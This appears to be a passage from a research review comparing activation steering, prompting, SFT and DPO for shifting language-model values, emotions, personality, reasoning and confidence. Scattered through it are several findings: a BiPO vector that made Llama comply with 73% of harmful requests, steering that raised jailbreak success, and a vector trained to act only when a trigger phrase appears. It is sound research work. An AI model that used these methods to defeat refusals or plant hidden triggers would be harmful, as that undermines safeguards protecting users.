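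SFT was fairly selective. It lowered ratings for the target value by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points. SFT was selective partly because the training data included the other values with their old ratings. A hedging dataset could similarly include settled questions with plain answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points. There are no matching figures for DPO or steering, so it is unclear whether SFT's larger effect came with larger side effects.

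Raising the weight of a value worked less well than lowering it. The average shift in the intended direction was 0.6 in Falcon, 3.6 in Llama and 2.1 in Qwen. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them. Stated confidence has a similar ceiling, so the best method for lowering it may not be the best for raising it.

Like the average shifts that Sauter and Schirmer measured, the score mixes changes of stance with changes in internal confidence. It doesn't measure how firmly the model would word its verdict.

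### Emotions and personality traits

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the methods on free text, which is closer to what a user reads. Llama 3.1 8B had to describe its feelings, invent a memory or complete an ambiguous story while expressing a given emotion. GPT-4o judged which emotion came across and graded the quality of the text from 1 to 5. These are some of the main results:

| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
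|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector in all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The researchers required a fluency of at least 4, which ruled out the strong vector in all layers. Among the remaining methods, prompting ranked first, SFT and the weaker vector were about equal, and DPO ranked last. DPO was also hard to control, because further training changed emotional expression unpredictably and consistently reduced text quality.

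However, each method in this table used the dataset that suited it best. Supplementary tests with a different judge model included some runs on the same data, and there the order was different:

| Data | Vector in two middle layers | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts labelled by emotion | 84.1% | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| First-person descriptions of feelings | 75.0% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

On the social media posts, the vector also damaged coherence least, scoring 3.2, compared with 2.5 for DPO and 1.1 for SFT. These runs used 256 training steps for DPO and 1,024 for SFT, and other lengths might have given better results. Still, they show that DPO does not always rank last.

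SFT did much better, at 71.9%, on a third dataset, which paired neutral sentences with emotional versions of the same content. This suggests SFT might also work for hedging, because a firm answer and a cautious version of it make a similar pair.

The vectors had an advantage because their source texts often began with an instruction to pretend to feel the emotion, which the researchers removed before SFT and DPO. When they also removed it for a vector built from Reddit comments, the success rate fell from 73.2% to 45.5%, compared with 31.5% for SFT on the same comments. Part of the vector's effect therefore came from activations produced by the instruction.

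Which method changed personality best depended on the test. SFT and DPO shifted extraversion strongly on a questionnaire but did worse on written responses, a known gap between multiple-choice and open answers. A steering vector applied to a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on the written tests.

### How far to increase the steering strength

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that such comparisons understate steering because they search too few strengths. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so a multiplier of 5 can be large in one layer and tiny in another. Blas and colleagues instead scale each vector so that a multiplier of 1 equals half the distance between the mean activations for two groups of statements, one expressing a trait and the other its opposite.

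The researchers increased the steering strength in whole units at every layer until the text stopped being fluent. The main rule was that average fluency had to stay at or above 95% of its unsteered level. The tests covered five personality traits, and GPT-5.1 scored short answers about what the model would do in imagined situations.

In 11 of 14 models, steering with the best layer and strength for each trait beat a prompt describing the trait. The three exceptions were all Gemma models. Combining the prompt with the steering vector beat either alone in 13 models.

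Blas and colleagues report that steering scored 3.6% to 16.4% higher than prompting. These percentages understate the difference, because a method with no effect already scores 6 out of a maximum of 10. In Olmo 3.1 32B, steering scored 8.5 and prompting scored 7.3, so steering's effect was nearly twice as large (2.5 points compared with 1.3).

Testing only low steering strengths can make an effective vector look weak. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by a roughly constant amount per unit of strength, so the behaviour's probability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model hedges in 2% of its answers and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds. The rate is then 5% at a strength of 1, 13% at 2, 53% at 4 and 89% at 6, so a search that stopped at 2 would miss most of the effect.

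Blas and colleagues go too far in saying that their results overturn the earlier finding that prompting is better. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had already made vectors outperform prompts on emotions by increasing the steering strength, but the text was then barely readable. Some of their extraversion results on written tests also favoured steering. Blas and colleagues changed other things too, including the text used to build the vectors and the length of the answers, which they capped at 64 tokens.

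The comparison also used the best steering layer and strength for each trait, apparently chosen on the same situations as the final test, but did no comparable search for the prompt. Some of steering's lead may come from this selection.

Fluency is a weak safeguard too, because the classifier checked whether sentences were linguistically acceptable, not whether they were true. In one example, the researchers steered Llama towards sadism while it wrote an essay about the film *Finding Nemo*. The essay was fluent but got the plot wrong, turning Nemo's father into a villain who enjoys his son's suffering. A hedging vector could likewise alter the facts in an answer, and the answer could still pass a fluency test.

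### Logical reasoning

Steering performed nearly as well as fine-tuning in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026). The model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of what it knows about the subject. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. Models often accept such arguments because the conclusion sounds right.

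The researchers trained a small network for each steered layer. It predicts activations like those the model would have if letters replaced words in the input, as in "All X need Y". Steering blends this prediction into the model's actual activations, so the correction varies with the input, unlike a CAA vector. They compared this method with SFT using a form of low-rank adapter.

Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and common knowledge agree and arguments where they conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20 points scores 72. The table gives the results for the three models that had both methods in every language group:

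| Model | English, steering / SFT | Six well-resourced languages, steering / SFT | Three low-resource languages, steering / SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.4 / 98.6 | 86.1 / 84.6 | 64.8 / 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.0 / 98.8 | 89.0 / 93.4 | 73.5 / 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1 / 88.1 | 75.4 / 78.2 | 53.0 / 53.7 |

Averaged over these models, steering leads by 1.3 points in English, entirely because of Mistral. SFT leads by 1.9 points in the other well-resourced languages and by 3.2 points in the low-resource ones. The paper's own averages put steering slightly ahead outside English, but they compare six steered models with three fine-tuned ones. The steering results also average three data splits, while SFT used only one, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that either method is better.

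Prompting the models to reason step by step did much worse, averaging 72.0 in English over six models, compared with 97.0 for steering. Prompting was the best method for emotions and the worst here, perhaps because models can already act angry when asked, whereas an instruction to reason carefully doesn't remove the bias. Hedging may require both writing "perhaps" on request, which is easy, and recognizing which claims experts dispute, which is harder.

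### Prompting as the baseline for confidence

Despite its name, *SteerConf* (2025) changes a model's stated confidence with prompts, not steering vectors. On most of its question sets, telling GPT-3.5 to be "very cautious" or "very confident" moved its stated confidence in the intended direction. Milder instructions, such as telling it to be "confident", sometimes moved it the other way.

Prompts gave similarly coarse control over emotions. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues told Llama to feel very little of an emotion, it still expressed that emotion in 59.6% of its open answers, compared with 79.9% when they asked for a very intense emotion. Another wording, with examples, gave a wider range, from 24.4% to 86.1%. A developer who needs a particular degree of hedging would therefore have to test each wording.

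Prompting and fine-tuning also beat steering on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark. The task is to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that the benchmark requires the concept even where it is irrelevant or makes no sense. A similar test for hedging would reward a model that adds "perhaps" to every answer.

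### Why the rankings differ

The comparisons disagree partly because they held different things equal:

| Comparison | Models | Data | Tuning effort | Steering strength | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, moral verdicts | Same three | Same statements, but ratings for SFT and opposing pairs for DPO and CAA | One adapter per value for SFT and for DPO | Layer chosen, no strength search reported | Same, verdict probabilities |
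| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, emotions | Same | Different datasets in the main results | Several settings tried for SFT and DPO | Several tried, with a minimum fluency | Same, emotion in open answers |
| Blas and colleagues, personality | Same, apart from one failed steering run | Trait description for the prompt, 1,000 statements per trait for the vector | No fine-tuning | Every layer, until fluency fell | Same, trait score in short answers |
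| Maraia and colleagues, reasoning | Same in English, but not in the averages for other languages | Same English arguments, but different numbers of splits | One SFT method | Ten values tried | Same, accuracy with a penalty for bias |

Each study used one outcome measure for all its methods, but the measures differ between studies. Nie and colleagues count a small shift in the probability of a verdict as success, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues count an emotion only if it is recognizable in the text. Which method performs best can also depend on the minimum fluency required. Prompting was the best way to express emotions with a minimum of 4, but the strong vector in all layers would have beaten it with a minimum of 2.

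Methods called "steering" also differ widely in how much training they involve. Maraia and colleagues trained networks on labelled arguments, so their result is weak evidence about steering with a vector that is only the difference between two averages. Likewise, the strong SFT results on moral verdicts don't show that preference tuning works, because DPO did poorly in the same study.

When comparing how fine-tuning and steering change confidence, the cleanest way to match their strength would be by their effect on hedging. Researchers could build DPO pairs and a CAA vector from the same firm and hedged answers, then choose the training length and the steering multiplier that each raise hedging on contested questions by the same amount, for example from 40% to 80%. Any difference in hedging on settled questions, in stance or in coherence would then reflect the methods' side effects rather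 than a difference in strength.

### Side effects

Strong steering can damage the content of an answer as well as its style. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered properties of summaries with difference-of-means vectors and found that large strengths consistently caused repetition and false statements. One way to avoid this is to combine weaker steering with a prompt, which gave the best balance between control and quality. The study didn't test fine-tuning.

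Goyal and Daumé looked for subtler damage by separating the effect on unrelated abilities from the effect on closely related behaviour, and by checking whether the related behaviour survives in harder conditions. Their test case was over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests.

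The study applied five steering methods to four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The training examples for the steering directions included harmful requests so that the models would keep refusing them. In most cases, the models answered more harmless requests, and their general knowledge changed little. The main exception was a trained vector in Qwen, which lowered accuracy on MMLU by 29 points. The refusal rate for plainly harmful requests changed by at most 10 points. But every method made every model less safe when the harmful request came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

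The equivalent for confidence would be a model that hedges on contested questions and still states settled facts plainly, but only while the user is neutral. If a user kept insisting that evolution is a hoax, the steered model might give way where the original would not. Measuring selectivity on neutral questions would not detect this. Of the 12 earlier works on steering that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, only two checked closely related behaviour, and none checked it under attack. Their own experiments did not include fine-tuning, so they don't show that steering is more fragile than DPO in this respect. DPO also has side effects, such as the terser code that Jiang and colleagues found after training on word preferences.

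Some side effects come from the behaviour itself, whichever method produces it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that Llama was easier to persuade to answer restricted requests when either a vector or a prompt made it joyful. Steering it towards joy or anger also made it less likely to correct false information in a question. A model made less confident might likewise stop correcting its users, and switching from steering to DPO wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

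A vector can also change traits other than its target. Blas and colleagues correlated the strength of steering on one personality trait with scores on the other four. The average absolute correlation was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. These correlations measure how consistently the other traits changed with steering strength, not how much they changed, though the paper describes them as the amount of change. The target trait generally changed most.

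Steering fewer tokens might reduce the damage, but it also weakens the effect. In the same study, adding the vector at every generated token worked best, followed by adding it at every second token. These experiments skipped tokens at fixed intervals. Hedging depends on a few words, such as the verb in "drought caused the collapse", so steering only around claims might weaken the effect less.

Adding more vectors to correct side effects, for example one to add hedging and another to hold the stance in place, may weaken the intended effects. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested combinations of vectors for writing preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on summaries and emails. With every method of combining them, the preferences showed up much less clearly as the number of vectors grew. Expressing the preferences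 more strongly made the text less coherent, and the best balance had to be found again for each setting. Some single vectors also had weaker effects on the writing tasks than on the style examples used to build them.

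## Experiments that separate the training objective from the place of the change

DPO changes a model's weights by optimizing the probability of whole answers. CAA changes the activations, using an average of the activations that appear as the model reads answers it didn't write. If DPO made a model hedge more selectively than CAA did, the comparison wouldn't show whether the cause was changing the weights or using optimization to find the change.

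Separating the effect of the training objective from the effect of the place of the change requires vectors found by optimization and weight changes derived from averages. Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained a vector with a loss like DPO's (*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, 2024). Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors and LoRA adapters with the same losses (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025). Ackerman (*Representation Tuning*, 2024) and Yang, Qiu and colleagues (*Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, 2025) instead trained weights to reproduce the effect of an averaged vector. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues examined what adapters learn under different objectives (*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

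| | Found by averaging activations | Found by training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Added to activations** | CAA; baselines in Cao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues | Vectors of Cao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues; trained vectors in Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 3 12B |
| **Stored in weights** | Ackerman, with an added loss on answers; Yang and colleagues | DPO and SFT; adapters of Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues; a risk-taking adapter in Gemma 3 12B |

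None of these experiments measured how firmly a model words its answers to contested questions. The closest, by Yang and colleagues, measured abstention on factual questions.

### Vectors trained with a preference loss

One of the questions used to build CAA vectors asks whether to keep a buried fortune in gold or report it to the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended the answer letter for keeping it, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, and had Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend keeping the gold. CAA takes its vector from the activations at that letter, but in this case those activations poorly predicted what the model would write.

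Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), trains the vector on complete answers. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}}(v)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the unsteered model, $\pi_{dv}$ is the same model with $dv$ added at one layer, and $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. When $d=1$, this is the DPO loss, except that training changes only $v$. When $d=-1$, the loss trains the vector so that subtracting it favours the rejected answer. A BiPO vector for hedging would favour "arguably" when added and "clearly" when subtracted.

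In free-text tests of four personas, such as power-seeking, BiPO moved the model's answers over a wider range than CAA. The gap was largest for harmful requests. The model refused all of them both without steering and with the CAA vector, but complied with 73% of them with the BiPO vector. Both methods add one vector at one layer, so the place of the change can't explain this gap.

The training text might explain why CAA did worse than BiPO, because CAA used answer letters and BiPO used full answers. Cao and colleagues also tested a vector averaged from full answers. It didn't make the model comply either, but it did help the model resist one jailbreak, cutting the success rate from 16% to 3%. BiPO cut it to 0%, and CAA didn't change it. The format of the text therefore seems to explain part of CAA's weakness.

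Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model holds the vector back when the wanted text is very unlikely, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), removes that comparison. For an added vector, it uses the margin

$$\Delta^{+}=\frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_w|}\log\pi_v(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_v(y_l\mid x),\qquad \beta^{+}=\max\bigl(\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi(y_w\mid x),\,1\bigr)$$

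where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the unsteered model gives the firm answer a log-probability 5 higher than the hedged one, $\beta^{+}$ is 5, so the hedged answer gets five times the weight. A second margin, $\Delta^{-}$, swaps the two answers. For this margin, the method doesn't subtract the vector but removes any positive component of the activation along it:

$$h'=h-\frac{\max(h\cdot v,\,0)}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\,v$$

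The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+})-\log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$.

Wu and colleagues tested four Gemma models on concepts from AxBench. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the request and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The scores below for the 2B and 9B models are averages over two sets of concepts. The 12B and 27B models were tested on different data, with longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the smaller models' scores.

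| How the change was found | Place | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |
| BiPO | Vector | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| BiPO | LoRA | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Imitating the wanted answers | Vector | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Imitating the wanted answers | LoRA | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| RePS | Vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| RePS | LoRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

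In the two smaller models, the choice of training loss affected scores far more than the choice between changing activations with a vector and changing weights with LoRA. Replacing BiPO with RePS raised the 9B score by 0.56 for the vector and 0.43 for LoRA. With RePS, LoRA scored 0.11 higher than the vector in the 2B model, but the vector scored 0.13 higher in the 9B model and almost 0.3 higher in the two largest. Imitation alone, which uses no rejected answers, produced most of the gain over the mean difference, so most of the benefit did not depend on preference pairs.

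The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the change is made, because the vector acted at one layer and the adapters at four. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search for good settings might have helped LoRA. The mean-difference scores come from earlier work, and that method didn't get the 72 tuning runs that each trained method got in the smaller models. The task also favours vectors, because the model has to mention the concept in every answer, whereas a model that hedges well has to leave many answers unchanged.

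BiPO's low scores may not carry over to hedging either. Most models already write "arguably" some of the time, so a hedged answer is much less unusual than an answer about programming that mentions a bridge.

### The same loss in Gemini

Researchers also trained BiPO vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 256 questions from TruthfulQA. On new multiple-choice questions, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. A LoRA adapter trained on the same questions raised it by 17.8 points, and putting the questions and their answers in the prompt raised it by 4. The vector and the adapter differed by about the standard error, 1.7 points, even though the adapter changed every layer and the vector acted at only one.

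On the next version of the model, the vector added 17.6 points, reaching 92.6%, but it no longer beat prompting. LoRA and a prompt with 256 examples both reached at least 95%. The vector hadn't become weaker, but the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. A steering method that beats prompting in one model may therefore do worse than prompting in the next version.

The gains on multiple-choice questions also carried over poorly to free-text answers. In the earlier version, a judge model rated the steered answers better in 56.6% of comparisons, but in the later one steering made them slightly worse. The researchers came to doubt TruthfulQA, since a vector could raise the score by capturing simple patterns in the answer options. They also found that BiPO and the plain DPO loss produced vectors that worked about equally well, so the random sign $d$ seems to add little.

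### Averaged vectors written into the weights

Ackerman used Llama 2 13B Chat to compare an honesty vector added during generation with the same vector trained into the weights. The vector was the mean difference between prompts that paired a true answer with an instruction to be honest and prompts that paired a false answer with an instruction to be dishonest. Representation tuning then adjusted attention matrices in layers 11 to 17 with the loss

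$$0.5\times\frac{1-\cos(h,v)}{2}$$

which is lowest when the activation $h$ points in the direction of $v$. A second loss on the answer letter, with a smaller weight, kept the text from degenerating. A third model had ordinary fine-tuning on the letters alone.

Two judge models compared answers to 41 open-ended prompts, such as a question to a travel agent about complaints against a resort. One judge rated the representation-tuned model's answer more honest in 51% of pairs and the other in 54%, while both chose the steered model's in 27%, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.13 and 0.10). Representation tuning did significantly better than fine-tuning on letters, which had no clear effect on open-ended answers.

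Moving the vector from activations to weights thus made no reliable difference, but changing the loss did. However, the data differed along with the loss, because the vector came from prompts with explicit instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the fine-tuning data had no such instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on full honest answers would have been a stronger baseline.

The method of Yang and colleagues, CASAL, trains a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. It samples ten answers to each question and calls the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. The vector $v$ is the mean activation for unknown questions minus the mean for known ones, at the last token of the prompt. Training then adjusts part of a single layer to minimize

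$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\lVert a+\alpha v-\hat a\rVert^{2}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\lVert a-\alpha v-\hat a\rVert^{2}$$

where $a$ is the layer's original output and $\hat a$ is its new output. Once training ends, the model runs without any added vector.

CASAL's new layer can reduce the loss only by responding differently to known and unknown questions. If the layer could only add a constant $b$, so that $\hat a=a+b$, the loss would be $2\alpha^{2}\lVert v\rVert^{2}+2\lVert b\rVert^{2}$, which is lowest at $b=0$, so CASAL can't simply be storing a constant vector. Hedging needs the same kind of selectivity, but between settled and contested questions.

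Yang and colleagues report that hallucination, meaning attempts to answer unknown questions, fell by about 30–40%. Individual results for Llama 3.1 8B vary more. The rate fell from 74% to 23% on PopQA, and from 51% to 32% on TriviaQA web questions after training on Wikipedia questions. The reported transfer from TriviaQA to EntityQA is less certain, because Yang and colleagues list the same hallucination rate and accuracy before training for EntityQA as for the TriviaQA web questions, although the refusal rates differ.

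CASAL matched SFT and DPO with about a twentieth of the training examples (640 instead of 12,800). The claim that it needs about 30 times less computation than LoRA-based tuning has several conditions:

- It counts operations per token during training. It leaves out the ten sampled answers per question, which Yang and colleagues treat as a shared cost because their SFT and DPO baselines use the same labels.
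- CASAL trains part of one layer on stored activations. A developer first has to find a suitable layer by steering at several and checking the answers.
- The evidence comes from short factual questions. Yang and colleagues leave long answers and reasoning models to future work.

CASAL was also fairly selective. The model refused 7% of known TriviaQA questions after CASAL, 14% after DPO and 8% before either. On PopQA, however, the model's accuracy on known questions fell from 91% to 85% after CASAL, but only to 90% after DPO.

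CAA reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but damaged answers to known questions, with accuracy falling to roughly 10% when the vector was added at layer 30. This doesn't show that changing weights is better than changing activations, because CAA's constant vector pushes the model towards abstaining on every question, while CASAL's targets push it to answer known questions and abstain on unknown ones. A fairer test would add a detector to CAA that identifies known questions and reverses the vector for them.

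### Fine-tuning that acts as a vector

An adapter's effect can depend on the input, but it doesn't necessarily. In one study, researchers trained copies of Gemma 3 12B on 288 choices between a safe and a risky option, such as a post certain to get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. One copy learned to choose the safe options and another the risky ones. Adapters in all layers reached about 97% accuracy on new questions, and an adapter in a single middle layer did about as well.

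The researchers ran the safe copy and the original model on a passage about poetry to see what the copy's layer 22 adapter had learned. They subtracted one model's feed-forward output from the other's at about 90 tokens. Except at the first token, the differences all pointed in nearly the same direction. The adapter was adding a constant vector, which favoured words such as "cautious" over words such as "thrilling".

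The researchers then trained a vector directly at that layer, and it was even more accurate than the adapter. Its cosine similarity with the adapter's vector was only about 0.5, so two quite different directions produced the same choices. A hedging vector from DPO could also differ from CAA's and still have the same effect. The Gemma copies learned only from chosen answers, not from pairs of chosen and rejected ones. A single direction like the one Raina and colleagues found after DPO may therefore result from many kinds of fine-tuning on a uniform behaviour.

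The researchers could even train a constant vector to produce risky choices when a trigger phrase was present and safe choices otherwise. The effect disappeared when they restored the original attention queries, which determine what the last token reads from earlier tokens. The vector had apparently changed the queries to match something found only in prompts with the trigger. A hedging vector might similarly affect only contested questions if they share a recognizable cue. But accuracy was much worse when training required ordinary behaviour without the trigger, which is closer to what a developer would want on settled questions.

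Huang and colleagues found that the training objective affects how much an adapter behaves like a set of steering vectors. In a LoRA adapter, matrix A sets the strength of each direction in matrix B. The researchers trained adapters in Qwen3 8B to label each token in a summary as faithful or unfaithful to the source document, then removed the classifier and used the adapted model to write summaries.

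Pushing activations along the directions in B changed how factual these summaries were, but had much less effect after SFT. The effect was clear when DPO started from the instruction-tuned model and much weaker when DPO followed SFT. All these adapters had the same rank, so the place of the change doesn't explain the differences, though the training runs also used different learning rates. The test may also suit SFT poorly because it used the difference between faithful and false tokens, which SFT doesn't learn to tell apart when it imitates summaries.

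Matrix A separated faithful from false tokens with an average AUROC of 0.75 after training with the token-labelling method, but only 0.63 after training with either DPO or SFT. DPO produced a usable direction, but the model did not learn well when to apply it. If the same happened with hedging, the model would also hedge on settled questions.

### What explains the advantage of training

When a change applies equally to every question, the training objective matters more than where the change is made. Results from Gemma and Gemini support this, as does the algebra, because adding a constant vector at every token is the same as changing a bias term. Training isn't always better than averaging, though. BiPO scored below the mean difference in three of Wu and colleagues' four comparisons, and DPO had almost no average effect on moral verdicts in Nie and colleagues' study.

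Changing the weights can work better than adding a constant vector to the activations when the change has to depend on the question. However, steering can also vary with the input, as in the reasoning experiments of Maraia and colleagues, so any input-dependent change may have the same advantage.

### An experiment on confidence

A direct test would fill all four cells of the table with the same model, layer and training answers. Each question would have a hedged and a firm answer that take the same stance. The hedged one would be preferred on contested questions and the firm one on settled questions. The conditions would be:

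| Condition | How researchers would obtain the change |
|---|---|
| Averaged vector | Mean activation for hedged answers minus the mean for firm ones, over all answer tokens |
| Trained vector | DPO loss, with only the vector free to change |
| Averaged change in weights | Train the layer to add the averaged vector on contested questions and nothing on settled ones |
| Trained change in weights | DPO loss, with only that layer's weights free to change |
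| Trained vector with variable strength | DPO loss on $h'=h+(c\cdot h)\,v$, where $c$ and $v$ are both learned |

In the fifth condition, the vector's effect can depend on the question, as the effect of the weights can. Researchers would match the methods so that they hedge equally often on contested questions, then compare how often they hedge on settled ones. They would also check the stance and quality of complete answers. All the questions would cover subjects absent from the training data. With 400 settled questions per condition, the difference between hedging rates of 10% and 20% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the gap.

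If both DPO-trained changes were more selective than both averaged ones, the training objective would be the better explanation. If only the weight changes kept answers to settled questions free of hedging, the fifth condition, a vector whose strength varies with the question, would show why. If that vector did equally well, the benefit came from responding to the question, and a developer could get it without changing the model's weights.
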